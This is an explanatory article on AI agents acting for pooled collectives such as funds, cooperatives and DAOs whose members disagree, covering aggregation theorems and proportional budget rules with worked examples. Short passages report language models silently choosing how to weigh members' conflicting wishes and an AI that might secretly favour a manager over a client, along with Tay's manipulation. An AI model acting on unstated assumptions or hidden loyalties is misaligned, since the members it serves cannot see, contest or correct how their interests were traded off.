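# AI agents acting for pooled collectives whose members disagree

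## What a pooled collective is, and where its members can disagree

A pooled collective is a group of people who put money or other assets into a common pool and let someone manage it as a whole. Examples include savers who buy into an investment fund, farmers who form a cooperative, and neighbours who share the cost of a courtyard. A member is a person with a claim on the pool, usually because they contributed to it. The agent is whoever decides or acts for the pool, and the mandate is the set of written instructions and limits under which the agent acts. The agent need not be human. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the word to robots, corporations and AI systems that follow a policy on behalf of two or more parties.

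Mandates are rarely complete. A mandate may set a goal of "long-term growth" without specifying how long the term is, or of "community benefit" when half the community wants a playground and half wants a car park. The agent then has to act for members who want different things.

### Four kinds of pool

An investment fund gathers money from many savers, and a manager uses it to buy stocks, bonds or other assets. Each share gives its holder part ownership of the portfolio and its income. Pension schemes often work in a similar way. *Optimal collective investment under regulatory uncertainty* (2026) models investors who never trade for themselves and instead hand their combined wealth to a single manager for expertise, economies of scale and convenience. Charitable money can also be pooled. In a donor-advised fund, donors give money to a sponsoring organisation and recommend where the grants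 should go. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) reports that one such organisation, Fidelity Charitable, paid out over $9 billion this way in 2020.

The International Cooperative Alliance, in *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, defines a cooperative as a "jointly owned and democratically-controlled enterprise" through which people meet common needs. Unlike shareholders, members of a traditional farm cooperative cannot sell their claims to anyone else, and the cooperative buys those claims back only at book value (Franken and Cook, 2015, *Investment Constraints in Agricultural Cooperatives*). Members therefore benefit mainly by using the business, through good prices and refunds on what they buy and sell there.

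A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that runs its votes and treasury on blockchain software. Members usually hold tradable tokens, and each token commonly counts as one vote.

Community resources, such as a pasture, a fishery, a forest, or a street's snow-clearing fund, are the oldest kind of pool. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) gives the example of a community that has property rights over a natural resource and must decide how fast to extract it. A country spending the proceeds of its sovereign wealth fund faces much the same decision on a larger scale. People often have a claim to these resources because they live in the place, even if they never paid in.

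### What members disagree about

Some disagreements are about what the money is for. Homeowners on a street might pool money for tree care, snow removal or security patrols, which are examples from Brandl and colleagues. A resident who drives to work at five in the morning wants the snow cleared, while a neighbour who works at home would prefer tree care. They could agree on every fact and still want to spend the money differently.

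Other disagreements concern facts. Critch and Russell imagine a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The robot could split the cake evenly, or it could promise the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet and only 20 from the even split, so both prefer the bet, although one of them will get nothing. Much investing works the same way, with a fund manager in place of the robot and next year's interest rates in place of the cake's colour.

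The example assumes that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and have kept their own. An agent should probably check this before it acts on any such bet, because people sometimes change their minds about facts when they see each other's evidence. Exchanging evidence would not help the neighbours with the snow and the trees.

Two savers can agree on the odds of an investment and still disagree about whether to make it, because one is more averse to risk. Such a dispute can look like one about facts, but better forecasts would not resolve it. Economists often describe aversion to risk with the utility function in *Optimal collective investment under regulatory uncertainty*, U(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is wealth and a higher γ means more aversion to risk. For a saver with a γ of 0.5, an even chance of turning $100 into either $150 or $75 is worth as much as a certain $109, so the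 saver would take it. For a saver with a γ of 3, the same gamble is worth about $95, so the saver would rather keep the $100.

Members may also disagree about how long to wait. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) includes an example devised by the economists Jackson and Yariv, a household of two people named Constantine and Patience. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5, meaning that a benefit one period from now is worth half as much to him as the same benefit today. Patience has a discount factor of 0.8. Suppose that a period is one year, that their pool can pay each of them $100 now or $150 next year, and that they value money in proportion to its amount. The later payment is worth $75 today to Constantine, so he wants the money now, but it is worth $120 to Patience, so she wants to wait.

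These differences appear in real pools, but they are small. Franken and Cook analysed 1,170 survey responses from members of three cooperatives: a grain business in Iowa, a group of corn growers behind an ethanol plant in Missouri, and the New Zealand dairy company Fonterra. They asked whether members supported investing in processing technology, which is expensive and slow to pay back, and 51% did. Members who planned to keep control of their farms for at least five more years were about six percentage points more likely to support it. Each additional commodity a member produced lowered the chance of support by about three points, presumably because a plant that handles one crop is less useful to a farmer who grows four.

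Neither effect is large. The model predicted 57% of the answers correctly, compared with 51% for guessing "yes" every time. The survey did not measure most of what divided these members, and response rates ranged from 8% to 31%. In a smaller finding, members whose lenders accepted cooperative shares as collateral at 90% or more of market value were about seven percentage points more likely to support the investment. Some apparent impatience may therefore be a shortage of cash, which an agent could ease with a loan without changing the investment plan.

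A vote alone does not show why a member disagrees. A farmer near retirement who votes against an ethanol plant may doubt the forecasts for ethanol, may want the money spent on grain storage, or may expect to be gone before the plant pays out. An agent that counts the vote without asking why cannot know whether to bring better forecasts, a different project or an earlier payout.

### Turning several wishes into one decision

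An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns members' separate preferences into one decision. Two simple rules are common. The sum rule, which philosophers would call utilitarian, chooses the option with the highest total satisfaction among members. The maximin rule compares the least satisfied member under each option and chooses the option where that member is most satisfied. Designers of software that recommends films or restaurants to groups call these rules "Additive Utilitarian" and "Least Misery".

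Aggregation rules can pick different winners from the same ratings. The numbers below come from a test case that Du (2026) gave to language models in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* This version keeps three of the five options and adds a setting. Two residents, Ines and Tom, rate three uses of a courtyard from 0 to 10.

| | Bench | Garden | Bicycle shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 4 | 1 | 4 |
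| Tom | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The sum rule picks the garden, with a total of 10. The maximin rule picks the bicycle shed, where the lowest rating is a 4. The ratings don't show which choice is right. Tom gains five points from the garden over the shed and Ines loses only three, which favours the garden. But the courtyard is also Ines's, and she would get almost nothing out of the garden, which favours the shed.

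Both rules also assume that a 9 from Tom means as much as a 9 from Ines would. If Tom just tends to rate things highly and his numbers should be halved, the garden's total falls to 5.5 and the shed's to 6, so the sum rule now favours the shed. An agent that adds up ratings is therefore judging how one person's ratings compare with another's, even if nobody asked it to.

### Why a pool is not a committee

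Ines and Tom had to choose one thing, as a committee does when it hires one candidate. The owners of a pool can often split their money, putting some into the garden and some into the shed. This allows compromises that a vote on a single winner could not reach. But many public projects, such as an ethanol plant, have a fixed cost that the pool must meet in full to get any benefit.

Members of a pool also have claims on what the agent spends, while committee members generally do not. Brandl and colleagues treat this as the main difference between their model and earlier work on public budgets, where the money comes from outside. They start from an Italian programme that lets taxpayers redirect 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation of their choice. More than 10 million people took part in 2017, redirecting over 300 million euros. Suppose the government asked each taxpayer for a list of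 acceptable organisations and then applied the sum rule, measuring each taxpayer's satisfaction by how much money goes to organisations on their list. All the money would go to whichever organisation appeared on the most lists. Taxpayers who thought that organisation not worth funding would have little reason to take part, since one more list would hardly ever change the result. A voluntary pool that outvotes a minority may therefore lose that minority's contributions the next year, a risk that a committee doesn't face when its money comes from outside.

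Some members can also leave. An investor in an ordinary mutual fund can sell the shares back to the fund at their current value. A member who leaves a traditional farm cooperative is paid only book value, at a time the board chooses. Villagers who share a pasture may be unable to leave without moving away. The agent's choice of rule matters more when it is harder for members to leave.

### Ten members and $10,000

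A small pool shows how much rules can differ when money is divisible. Ten members each contribute $1,000, for a total of $10,000. Three projects, A, B and C, can each use any amount.

| Number of members | Paid in by each | Projects they approve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1,000 | A only |
| 3 | $1,000 | B or C |
| 1 | $1,000 | C only |

A member's satisfaction is the total money that goes to projects the member approves, no matter who contributed it. If the agent splits the $10,000 by sending a dollars to A, b to B and c to C, then each of the six has a satisfaction of a, each of the three has b + c, and the last member has c.

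This example follows the simplest version of the model in *Funding Public Projects* and is deliberately crude. The three members in the middle row don't mind whether their money goes to B or C. No member cares less about funding a project once it has plenty, and no one is unsure of the facts or in a hurry, so the members disagree only about purpose. Equal contributions also simplify the example, because a member who had paid in $5,000 could reasonably ask to count for more than one who had paid in $1,000. Even in this simple case, rules that look sensible divide the $10,000 in very different ways.

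### What changes when the agent is an AI

Asking people what they want used to take a lot of work, so institutions did little of it. The Italian tax return lets a taxpayer name only one organisation from a list of more than 57,000, although presumably many would be happy to name several. An AI agent could ask each taxpayer for every organisation they want to support and follow up on unclear answers. In a ten-member pool, it could consult everyone before every payment, if they had the patience.

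An AI agent can also act around the clock. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) covers software agents that help run the treasuries of firms, DAOs and funds by paying suppliers, rebalancing holdings, moving idle cash and responding when a lender demands more collateral. Their speed is useful, but a misconfigured or manipulated agent can move real assets just as fast. When a pool's members disagree, an agent that rebalances every hour also settles their disagreement thousands of times a year, in steps too small for anyone to call a vote on, whereas a board that meets quarterly would argue about only four sets of decisions.

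Software can follow a rule exactly, which human trustees do not always do. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a design for a DAO treasury in which several agents propose investments, others assess the risks, and a single execution agent carries out only the proposals that meet conditions written on the blockchain. The execution agent has no influence over strategy. Language models can also follow rules exactly, at least on small problems. Du told three of them to apply the sum rule or the maximin rule to cases like the courtyard, and they picked the correct winner in all 1,500 trials.

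When given no rule, the same models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of the cases where the two rules conflicted, without first asking how to weigh the two people's wishes. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found that when preferences were too incomplete to settle a question, models tended to make their own assumption and seldom stated it. Similarly, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that the people who build AI systems usually combine stakeholders' conflicting preferences implicitly, or do not combine them at all.

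A member who sees only the result cannot tell how it was reached. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) considers a client who instructs a manager, who instructs an AI system. The system might look for whatever serves the client best while keeping the manager content, or whatever serves the manager best while keeping the client from leaving. A client who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which. In a pool, the members' interests also conflict with one another. The member who approves only C can see how much money reached C. If the amount is zero, that member cannot tell from the payment record whether the group or the agent chose the rule that produced it.

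## Theorems on merging members' aims into one objective

An agent that acts for several people would be easiest to run if it had one goal. Members would state their wishes, someone would merge these into a single objective, and the agent could then plan as if it worked for one person. Economists have studied the merging step for about 75 years and found several ways to do it. Each has drawbacks, which depend on whether the members disagree about aims, facts, timing or risk.

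### When the agent knows only rankings

Suppose a third resident, Noor, joins Ines and Tom in the courtyard, and each of them ranks the three options without rating them.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Shed | Bench | Garden |
| Tom | Garden | Shed | Bench |
| Noor | Bench | Garden | Shed |

Ines and Tom prefer the shed to the bench, Ines and Noor prefer the bench to the garden, and Tom and Noor prefer the garden to the shed. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, in which each option loses to one of the others. If the agent puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the option saved for last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome.

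The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every method of turning members' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and set four conditions:

- The method produces a group ranking without cycles, whatever the members' rankings are.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher too.
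- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.

No method meets all four conditions. But in some pools, the full range of rankings never arises. When members choose how much of a fund to keep in cash, for example, each may have a favourite percentage and like others less the further they are from it. Majority votes then don't cycle, and the median member's favourite wins. This result doesn't apply to the bench, the garden and the shed, because they can't be placed in order along a line the way percentages can.

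The agent can also ask members for ratings, not just rankings. Adding up ratings never produces a cycle or makes anyone a dictator, but it brings back the problem of comparing one member's ratings with another's. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this method, so the theorem is a weaker obstacle for an agent that can interview its members than for an election with paper ballots.

### Why members exaggerate

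Members have a reason to exaggerate their ratings. When Ines and Tom rated honestly, the garden beat the shed by 10 points to 8. If Ines had given the shed 10 and everything else zero, the shed would have won by 14 to 9, and she would have got an option she honestly rates at 4 instead of one she rates at 1. Tom can do the same for the garden. If both exaggerate, the two options tie at 10, and the agent learns only each resident's first choice.

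A rule is strategyproof if no member ever gains by misreporting preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the only strategyproof rule is to let one member decide everything, provided that at least three outcomes can win, members may hold any preferences, and the rule doesn't use chance. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof.

Gibbard later considered rules that use chance. One such rule draws a member at random and follows that member's wishes. It is strategyproof, since nobody gains by naming anything but their true favourite, but a single draw decides how the whole pool is used. If the money can be divided, the pool could instead spend part of the budget on each member's favourite, in proportion to that member's chance of being drawn.

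The agent can also use side payments, charging each member for the loss that their report causes the others. This removes the gain from exaggerating if members value money in the same way, and pools have money to use for this. However, a rich member can easily afford a charge that would deter a poor one from reporting their preferences.

### Watching what members do

An agent could learn what members want from their behaviour instead of asking them. In an assistance game, an agent tries to serve a person whose wishes it must infer from the person's actions. This works well with one person, because both want the same result. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different wishes and finds that Gibbard's theorems apply here too. If members' actions matter to them mainly as signals to the agent, they have a reason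 to act in ways that misrepresent their wishes.

Suppose an agent sets a pool's share of stocks at the average share in two members' private accounts. One member holds 10% in stocks. The other wants the pool to hold 30%, and can get that by holding 50% in her own account. A widely used family of learning methods matches an average in this way. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved in a later version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that a computer can quickly find a member's best distortion under these methods, so a pool that uses them can't rely on cheating being difficult.

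The member with the 50% account does lose something by pretending, since she now holds more stocks than she likes. The later paper shows how this kind of loss can deter lying. Let β be the importance of a member's own action relative to the agent's. If all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M, and β is greater than M, then members do best by being honest under any rule. For a single choice, this is because a member who lies loses at least β and gains at most M.

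Smaller personal consequences also discourage lying. Suppose three members vote on three options, ties are broken at random, and each member's values for the options sum to 1. A member can gain by lying only if the other two vote for that member's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth a third on average, while a vote for the second choice makes it win. Lying is better if the second choice is worth more than a third, which is true for a third of all possible sets of values. If members must also live with the option they vote for in their own lives, and this counts as much as the group's decision, the share falls to a ninth.

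By this reasoning, members' own purchases and savings are better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. Fickinger and colleagues point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from anonymous Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, without facing any consequences themselves. However, a pool often exists to provide things that members don't buy alone. Hardly anyone builds a private courtyard, for example, so members' own spending gives little evidence of how much they want a shared one.

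Even when members act honestly, their choices may not show the agent which project has the highest total value. Suppose one member values three projects at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle project has the highest total, 0.8, but neither member would choose it. One proposed remedy is for the agent to let members choose in turn and refuse to pay for anything a member has already picked, which reveals their second and third choices. The agent then learns how each member ranks the projects, but not how strongly they prefer one to another. In the worst case, the best possible total exceeds what the agent achieves by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of projects.

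### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Set honesty aside and suppose the agent knows exactly what each member wants. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave conditions under which it should maximise a weighted sum. Each member, and the agent, must choose among gambles by expected utility, meaning the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. All of them must use the same probabilities. And the agent must respect unanimity, so that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The agent's objective then has the form

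W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is member i's utility and wᵢ is a fixed weight.

Choices between gambles show the relative strength of a member's preferences, which rankings don't. If Tom would give up a guaranteed shed for an even chance of the garden or the bench, he prefers the garden to the shed more strongly than he prefers the shed to the bench. But his choices don't show how his utility compares with Ines's. That comparison depends on the weights given to their utilities, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify.

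A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another. Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that even a policy of serving one member and ignoring the other can be Pareto-optimal. He adds that some weights on the members' aims leave a member worse off than acting alone, which matters in any pool that members can leave. Weights proportional to contributions are an obvious choice for a pool, but they have to be justified by fairness or by a contract.

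### When members hold different beliefs

The weighted sum fails if members use different probabilities. With fixed, equal weights, the robot cuts the cake in half whether it is red or green, because cutting it gives a total of 40 and giving Alice the whole cake gives only 30. Critch and Russell checked every other set of weights. The robot always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, always gives her everything if it is above two thirds, and always gives Bob everything if it is below one third. No fixed weights produce the bet that both of them preferred.

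Their main theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal agent does instead. At each step it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂]

Here E₁[U₁] is member 1's expected utility under their own beliefs, and P₁(observations) is the probability that member 1's original beliefs assigned to the agent's observations, given its actions. So the agent judges each member's interests by that member's beliefs, and gives more weight to members whose predictions come true. If everyone has the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

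Suppose Alice and Bob own a lending pool and start with equal weights. Alice puts the chance that a loan will be repaid at 90%, and Bob puts it at 50%.

| | Alice | Bob | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repaid | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 64:36 |
| Loan not repaid | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 17:83 |

Alice and Bob both have a reason to agree to this, because each expects, by their own odds, to end up with 60% of the weight on average, though they can't both be right.

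If three such loans in a row are repaid and neither Alice nor Bob changes their odds, Alice's weight rises to 85%, and after ten it reaches 99.7%. That weight applies to everything the agent does from then on, even though being right about borrowers is no evidence that Alice's favourite use of the profits is better than Bob's. Critch concedes that this is a little counterintuitive, and compares it to settling a bet. He also warns that members may have incentives to misstate their beliefs or to exaggerate how well they could do without the deal.

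### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The argument for shifting weights assumes that the agent should carry out the bet because Alice and Bob both prefer it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, denies that such unanimity gives the agent any reason to do so.

Mongin gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modern neighbour. One camp in the poor country wants the bridge because it expects a flood of foreign goods and people to end a way of life it considers backward. The other camp loves the old ways and wants the bridge because it expects only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because the camps agree on the choice but disagree about what the bridge will do and whether the old ways are worth keeping.

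The agreement is fragile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the flood is worth +10 to the modernisers and −10 to the traditionalists, while a quiet bridge that leaves the old ways in place is worth −2 and +2. Modernisers put the chance of a flood at 80%, so they value the bridge at 7.6. Traditionalists put it at 10%, so they value the bridge at 0.8. If the two camps settled on one estimate, at least one of them would stop supporting the bridge. The traditionalists would oppose it if the shared estimate were above one in six, and the modernisers would oppose it if the estimate were below that.

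Mongin argues that whoever acts for a group needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one, since people can prefer things out of habit or without having thought about the consequences. The only reasons available are the members' own. If the members all want a bridge but for conflicting reasons, the agent has no ground for building it or for refusing to.

One could reply that the buyer and seller of a share usually disagree about its prospects, yet few would call the sale illegitimate. Alice and Bob also know each other's beliefs when they agree to the bet. An agent can respect a bet that its members knowingly made, but it should avoid constructing one from answers they gave separately.

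To tell the cases apart, the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed in 2014 that a unanimous preference should count only if a single set of probabilities could justify it for everyone. If two members put a company's chance of success at 60% and 80%, and both would invest at either figure, their preference passes this test. The bridge example fails. The cake example also fails, because on any shared estimate of the cake's colour, at least one of the pair does worse from the bet than from an even split.

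Mongin also showed that an agent can go wrong even by adopting a belief that all members share. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn with a few white balls and many black ones, look at it in private and put it back. The agent asks whether the number of white balls drawn was even, and both say that this is unlikely. Each must have drawn a white ball, since someone with a black ball would expect the total to be zero, which is even. The total is therefore two, which is also even, so both people are wrong. They would have worked this out if they had told each other their answers. An agent that interviews members one at a time should therefore let them see each other's estimates before it averages them.

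Members can also come to regret the deal. After a default, Alice has 17% of the weight in a pool that used to give her equal weight. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their scheme works only if members still uphold the deal once its bets are settled. Alice has good reason to reopen it, or to leave if she can. A bet for a fixed sum of money, held in escrow, would be easier to enforce and would not change the agent's priorities.

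### The hotel that never expands

Differences in patience cause a similar problem. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, imagine that Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at any time. Each pays $1 million and earns nothing in the year they expand, then earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

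For a member with discount factor λ, waiting k years and then expanding is worth (3 − 4λᵏ + 7λᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − λ). In millions of dollars at today's value, this gives:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand now | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Wait 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Wait 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Wait 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

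Alice would expand now and Bob never would. The sum rule favours waiting two years.

Now suppose the agent makes a new plan every year, again with equal weights. In the first year it decides to wait for two years. A year later the hotel and the table are unchanged, so it again decides to wait for two years. It never expands, and the total is 13.5. This is Bob's favourite outcome, although nobody decided in his favour. Foresight would not help, because at equal weights expanding today is worse than every alternative, so the agent prefers to wait whatever it expects to do later.

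An agent can avoid this by remembering its plan. Bahmani and colleagues proved that the best plan needs no memory beyond a count of the years that have passed, and that after a certain point it follows the most patient member, using the others' wishes only to break ties. They also give an algorithm that finds the plan efficiently, as long as no two discount factors are almost equal. An agent without a counter does worse, though it can improve its results a little by choosing at random. Expanding with probability one in four each year gives an expected total of 13.67. Finding the best memoryless plan is computationally hard in general.

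### Consistent over time, or a dictatorship

The hotel is an instance of a general result, which the example of Constantine and Patience also illustrates. To the two of them together, $100 each now is worth $200 and $150 each next year is worth $195, so the sum rule chooses the $100 payments. If both options are pushed back a year, the totals become $130 and $133.50, and the rule chooses the $150 payments. Once that year has passed, the rule will switch to the $100 payments, even though Constantine and Patience are each consistent over time.

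Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied members who share one stream of payments but have different discount factors. They proved that any collective objective that respects unanimous preferences and is consistent over time must use the discount factor of one particular member. If no two members are equally patient, that member is a dictator.

Their proof shows why averaging the members' discount factors fails as a compromise. The table below gives their example in dollars. One member cares only about the present (a discount factor of 0), and another doesn't discount the future at all (a factor of 1). The 0.5 column uses the average of the two factors.

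| Payments now, next year and the year after | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $100, $100, $100 | 100 | 175 | 300 |
| B: $101, $94, $106 | 101 | 174.50 | 301 |
| C: $102, $94, $103 | 102 | 174.75 | 299 |

Both members prefer B to A, but an agent that uses their average discount factor, 0.5, prefers A and so overrules everyone it works for. Voting does not help either, because adding a third member whose discount factor is 0.5 creates a cycle in which majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C.

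People who choose for others have the same problem. In laboratory experiments, Jackson and Yariv asked subjects to choose payment streams for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects favoured the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

In this theorem, Jackson and Yariv count an agent as consistent only if it evaluates the future in the same way every year. Millner and Heal (2016) showed in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that, without this requirement, an agent can stick to its plan and still serve every member if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year. In the hotel example, Alice and Bob's weights start at 50:50, move to 67:33 after one year and reach 80:20 after two. With these weights, the best choice after one year is to wait another year, and the best choice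 after two is to expand at once, as the agent planned.

This is close to how Critch and Russell treat beliefs. In both cases, the members' weights start equal and then change by a factor the members could have agreed to in advance, and an agent that resets the weights breaks the deal. The drift is also just as strong, leaving Bob with 0.1% of the weight after ten years.

An example from Millner and Heal suggests that this is fair to Bob. Twins, Ada and Bertha, inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. If the planner then weighted the twins equally again and considered only the future, the planner would take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. Most people would probably object that Ada has already had her share. Bob is in Ada's position, since the two years of waiting were for his benefit.

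The defence works only while the membership stays the same. Someone as impatient as Bob who buys into the hotel in the tenth year was not a member in those early years. Millner and Heal themselves think fresh weights may be more realistic when one group of people succeeds another. A pension fund has both long-standing and new members, so it could keep the drifting weights for existing plans and give newcomers a full say in new plans.

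### Sharing risk like one investor

The theory is most encouraging when members disagree about risk. In "The Theory of Syndicates" (1968), the economist Robert Wilson asked when a group that shares an uncertain payoff can act as one investor. If members have the same beliefs and the agent can divide gains and losses freely, an efficient division gives each member a share of each extra dollar proportional to their risk tolerance. The group then chooses like a single person whose risk tolerance is the sum of the members'.

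Suppose Mei and Karl each have the utility function −e^(−x/T), where x is a gain or loss and T is risk tolerance. T is $10,000 for Mei and $30,000 for Karl. Their pool can take an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $10,000. If they split the result equally, the gamble is worth about −$80 to Mei, who would refuse it, and about $1,570 to Karl, who would accept it. If Mei takes a quarter of the result and Karl takes three quarters, the gamble is worth about $560 to her and $1,690 to him. With this split they agree on every gamble, because each ranks the pool's gambles exactly as a single investor with a risk tolerance of $40,000 would.

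Full agreement of this kind needs utility functions of a similar shape. For the two savers described earlier, with γ of 0.5 and 3, no fixed percentage split would produce it. The efficient arrangement gives the bolder saver a growing share as the pool gets richer. The agent can still act as one investor with fixed weights, but each saver may then disagree with some of its choices. If their beliefs also differ, they will want to bet against each other, which raises the same problem as the cake example.

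Many pools also can't divide gains and losses unevenly. An ordinary mutual fund pays the same return on every share, so its manager has to pick one level of risk for both Mei and Karl. A fund could get closer to Wilson's solution by selling two classes of shares, one that takes the first losses and most of the gains, and another that carries less risk and pays less.

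## Rules that divide the money in proportion to members' wishes

Much of the difficulty in merging members' aims comes from looking for a single shared plan. A pool that can split its money could instead put each member's contribution towards what that member wants. The earlier $10,000 pool, into which ten members each paid $1,000, is small enough to compare the rules for this by hand. Six members approve only project A, three approve both B and C, and one approves only C.

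### Four ways to divide $10,000

| | A | B | C | Satisfaction of each of the six | Each of the three | The last member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | $10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Members give separately | $6,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Maximin rule | $5,000 | 0 | $5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Nash product rule | $6,000 | 0 | $4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

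The sum rule gives everything to A, which has six backers against four for C and three for B. The other four members get nothing for their $4,000.

If members gave separately and the three flexible ones split their money evenly, everyone would get something. But the three don't mind whether their money goes to B or C, so moving B's $1,500 to C would help the last member and leave the three no worse off.

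The maximin rule makes this improvement and then takes another $1,000 from A, so the six do worse than if they had spent their money on A themselves. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) point out in *Fair mixing* that the rule does not depend on how many members share each preference. If 99 members approved only A and one approved only C, it would still split the money equally between A and C. They think the rule makes sense for a club that must offer every member some important training, but not for a public budget.

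The Nash product rule chooses the division that maximises the product of members' satisfactions. Here no member does worse than under separate giving, and the last member gains 1,500. Total satisfaction, which the sum rule maximises, is 52,000, compared with 60,000 under that rule, so proportionality lowers it by 13%.

### How the Nash product rule works

With amounts in thousands of dollars, the rule maximises

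a⁶ × (b + c)³ × c

because six members have a satisfaction of a, three have b + c and one has c. Money in B helps only the three, who would be just as happy to see it in C, so b is zero and the product becomes a⁶ × c⁴. Moving a little money from C to A raises the logarithm of this product at a rate of 6/a and lowers it at a rate of 4/c. The best division is where the two rates are equal. Since a + c = 10, that means a = 6 and c = 4.

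The rule in effect counts percentage changes, so a 1% gain for one member matters as much as a 1% gain for another who paid in the same amount. This removes one problem with adding up ratings. Tom's habit of rating things highly could change the sum rule's choice for the courtyard, but doubling all his ratings would double the product for every option and leave the Nash choice unchanged.

Among rules that maximise the sum of some function f of members' satisfactions, only the one that maximises the product of satisfactions divides the money proportionally. If six members want only A and four want only C, a rule of this type gives $6,000 to A and $4,000 to C only if 6 × f′(6) = 4 × f′(4). Similar equations must hold for every other pair of group sizes. They all hold only if f′(x) is proportional to 1/x, which makes f a logarithm, and maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising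 a product.

Brandl and colleagues describe a simple way to compute the result. The agent starts by dividing the pool evenly among the projects. In each round, every member spreads their own contribution over the projects they approve, in proportion to what those projects received in the round before. Here the first round gives the same result as separate giving. After that, the three flexible members keep shifting their money towards C, and B's money falls by a quarter each round, from $1,500 to $1,125 to $844, and to about $113 by the tenth round. Members can also see from the process that the six paid for A and the other four paid for C.

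The exact amounts are sometimes irrational numbers, so the agent may have to use a close approximation. Checking a split is easier than finding one. Each project's score is the sum of its backers' contributions, each divided by that backer's satisfaction. The split is correct if every funded project scores exactly 1 and no other project scores more than 1. A scores 6 × 1,000/6,000 = 1, C scores 4 × 1,000/4,000 = 1, and B scores 3 × 1,000/4,000 = 0.75. If the agent published members' approvals without their names, anyone who doubted a payment could repeat this calculation.

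### The core

A group of members has grounds to leave if they could take out what they paid in and spend it in a way that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. The core is the set of outcomes in which no group has grounds to leave.

In the example, the six can spend $6,000 on A by themselves, so an outcome in the core must give A at least that much. The other four can put $4,000 into C, which would give each of them a satisfaction of 4,000, so they would have grounds to leave unless C already received that amount. Together these demands use up the whole $10,000, so the Nash division is the only one in the core. The four would have reason to leave under the sum rule, as would the six under the maximin rule. Separate giving is also outside the core, but only the last member would gain if the four left together, since the other three are flexible and would gain nothing. Under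 a looser definition, in which everyone who leaves must gain, separate giving is in the core too.

Other pools may have many outcomes in the core, but the Nash division is always one of them when projects can use any amount of money. To see why, suppose a group leaves, and multiply each member's contribution by the ratio of their new satisfaction to their old. No project scores above 1, so each dollar the group spends adds at most 1 to the sum of these figures, and the sum can't exceed the group's total contribution. If one member's ratio is above 1, another's must therefore be below 1, so no member can gain without another losing.

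### When one member pays in more

Now suppose that the last member, who approves only C, pays in $5,000 instead of $1,000. The Nash product rule weights each member by contribution, so it maximises

a⁶ × (b + c)³ × c⁵

and divides the $14,000 into $6,000 for A and $8,000 for C. The extra $4,000 has all gone to C, and the six are no worse off.

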